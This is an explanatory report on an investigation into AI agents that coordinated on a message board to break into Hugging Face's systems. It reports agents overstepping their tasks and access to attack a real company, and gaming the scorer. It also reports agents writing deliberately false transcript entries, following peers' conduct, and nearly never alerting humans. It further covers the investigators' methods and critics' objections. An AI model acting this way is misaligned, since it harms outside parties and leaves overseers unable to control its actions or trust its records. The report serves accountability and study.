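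So some of what looks like devotion to the group came from agents misjudging their own prospects. But agents also shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". Agents still weighed their own interests, though. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to take part, then withdrew minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

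### Why agents joined the attack

The investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label the reasons each one expressed. An agent could have several:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
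| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software in the agent's own task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Each agent had three to four of these reasons on average. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The early news account therefore described a real motive, but probably not the main one.

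Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment or a division of labor. This counts against the idea that a few coordinators gave orders and the rest obeyed. Some agents had no clear plan. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem".

The board's main coordinator had a more ambitious hope. It thought Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the software that the agents had to break into, which would let them substitute easier tasks. It sent agents to look for a connection, although it thought one unlikely. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if this hope was its real reason. But its transcript ends shortly afterward, so it may have run out of budget. Of the 100 agents, 25 had a similar aim, which was to reset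 their own targets. Like the directors of the medical supply company, the agents supported the same act for different reasons.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the agents in the opinion experiments, this one cited the conduct of others as a reason to join. Another agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

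### What single agents can explain

The investigators could trace several agents' contributions. On July 9, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had access. An agent called 38148c took up the search and made two discoveries, on July 10 and early on July 11, that made it possible to get into the company's systems. Another agent repeated the second discovery and posted the result. MARB051 then left its earlier project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the work. Hundreds of agents joined, and that afternoon JAN183411 gained much deeper access. The investigators could read what the agent was thinking when it took many of these steps.

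No single agent's reason explains the whole sequence. The founder wanted a dataset that might contain useful information, and the investigators report nothing to suggest that it planned an attack by 700 agents. It also misunderstood how the board began. When replies arrived, it thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and it apparently did not realize how much its own message had inspired them. If an investigator had asked the founder how the collective started, it could have given a sincere but mistaken answer.

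The importance of the coordinators is also hard to measure. Activity on the board fell sharply after July 12, when all eleven agents that an AI classifier had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped running. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators don't know, so the fall doesn't show what would have happened if only the coordinators had stopped.

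### What the message board added

The board let an agent continue work that another had begun. The main coordinator learned of findings and open projects from the founder's notes, and also picked up the false belief about the scorer. The board also made possible some experiments that no lone agent could have run for its own benefit. In these, a message reached the board only after the volunteer had submitted its answer and stopped running, so only the other agents could learn the result.

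Once an agent confirmed that it could get data out of Hugging Face, participation in the attack quickly rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. This is good evidence that the messages influenced the agents, because agents working in isolation would not have known of the discovery.

At least one objection also appeared on the board. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed the email as unwanted contact and an attempt to manipulate a real person. The first agent called this a "Clear VETO" and seems to have obeyed. The consultants in Shen and colleagues' study often ignored colleagues who objected, whereas here the rule let one agent veto another's plan. But 38148c's discoveries had made the attack possible, so it objected to only a small part of what the group was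 doing.

In these cases the coordination structure met the conditions of representation and guidance. There is less evidence that the group had a reason its members lacked, because 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour individually expressed an interest in the scorer. The structure mainly helps explain how a concern that began with a few agents became a project for hundreds.

### What the shared model can explain

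About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which the investigators call HPIM ("highly persistent internal model"). Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes one internal model as the main driver.

The 95% figure is weak evidence by itself. If 95 of every 100 agents that OpenAI launched ran HPIM, we would expect the same share in the attack even if both models were equally inclined to join. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many agents ran each model, how many of each group had impossible tasks, and how many could have found the board.

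Better evidence comes from agents that did the same thing without contact. Other agents had started a different board about five hours before the founder posted its first message, and the founder did not know about it. Agents had also communicated in June. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the shared system they had used, and it says this erased all the messages there. OpenAI began launching new agents on July 7, and some of them were communicating by the following afternoon. Since the old messages were gone, the new agents must have started for some reason other than reading them.

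The history of personal mailboxes on the board shows how investigators can separate a shared tendency from imitation. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent became frustrated with the number of messages and created its own. These two agents seem to have reached the idea independently, which is unsurprising if they were copies of one model. Later a third agent inspected a mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention", so it got the idea from the board.

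But the agents shared a situation as well as a model. Many had impossible tasks, used the same system and had read the same paper, so another model might have behaved similarly. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to a different model, or by giving HPIM only tasks that were possible. The investigators could not run HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

The investigators did not study how training produced the behavior. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests from strangers as instructions. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The action plan in OpenAI's technical report covers pretraining and reinforcement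 learning (training by reward). OpenAI evidently thinks its models are part of the cause, but the outside investigators could not check this.

### How the investigators matched messages to agents

The investigators had a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

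OpenAI initially gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much these covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could find the writer of only 3. OpenAI searched again and found 6. The agents in the initial set had therefore written only a minority of the messages about the attack, even though OpenAI had selected them as relevant to it.

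OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. Some were already in the first set. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. This time an AI analyst traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them, identified a likely author for 6 more, and found no author for the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

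To trace each message's influence, the investigators asked a model to pick out the most important messages each agent had written or read. The model also rated, by its own judgment, how much each message had changed what its reader did. By matching writers with readers, the investigators could follow a project from one agent to the next.

Claims about who inspired whom also depend on the order of events, but the transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had checked the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An agent could also post under any name, but the investigators found that a name usually referred to one agent. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began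 signing their messages so that others could verify the author.

### Gaps and altered records

Most of the transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, and some communication took place outside the main board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, also contain false entries that agents deliberately produced. The ones investigators found were small, obvious tests, but investigators could not rule out subtler changes. In these known cases, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers, and they seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. The record of their reasoning may therefore be more intact than the record of their actions, though a chain of thought can also omit the reasons an agent acted.

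A more serious limitation for the study of reasons is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of the reading. The investigators checked some of its work by hand, but there was too much to check thoroughly. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the act.

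This bias matters more for judging why an agent acted than for identifying who wrote a message. Investigators can check an author's name against a transcript, but an analyst that sympathizes with an agent may describe a selfish motive as a generous one. The investigators warned that their examples might make the agents seem too well-meaning or too well coordinated. They also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

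### Criticisms and replies

Some critics object to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and it could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators also depended on its goodwill for access, and may need it again after a future incident. They answer some of these objections in their report. They set out the terms there and state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although they accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. When they asked for more data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided it.

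The investigators also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. The admission supports the critics, though the investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can take the disclosed pressures into account, but they cannot tell what a less constrained team would have found.

Another criticism is that the investigation focused on July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One critic argued that the investigators should have insisted on studying the origins of this cooperation or withdrawn. The reply was that root causes were outside the agreed scope, as the report acknowledges. That is a fair defense of the report's honesty, but the narrow scope still limits what anyone can conclude from it. The evidence shows in detail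 how one board grew, but much less about why the agents were so ready to build it.

Critics also questioned the use of Sol to examine a group that included copies of itself. The investigators said nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. That justifies using a model, but not necessarily Sol. A model from another developer could have labeled the motives of the same 100 agents, and people could have read the cases where the two models disagreed.
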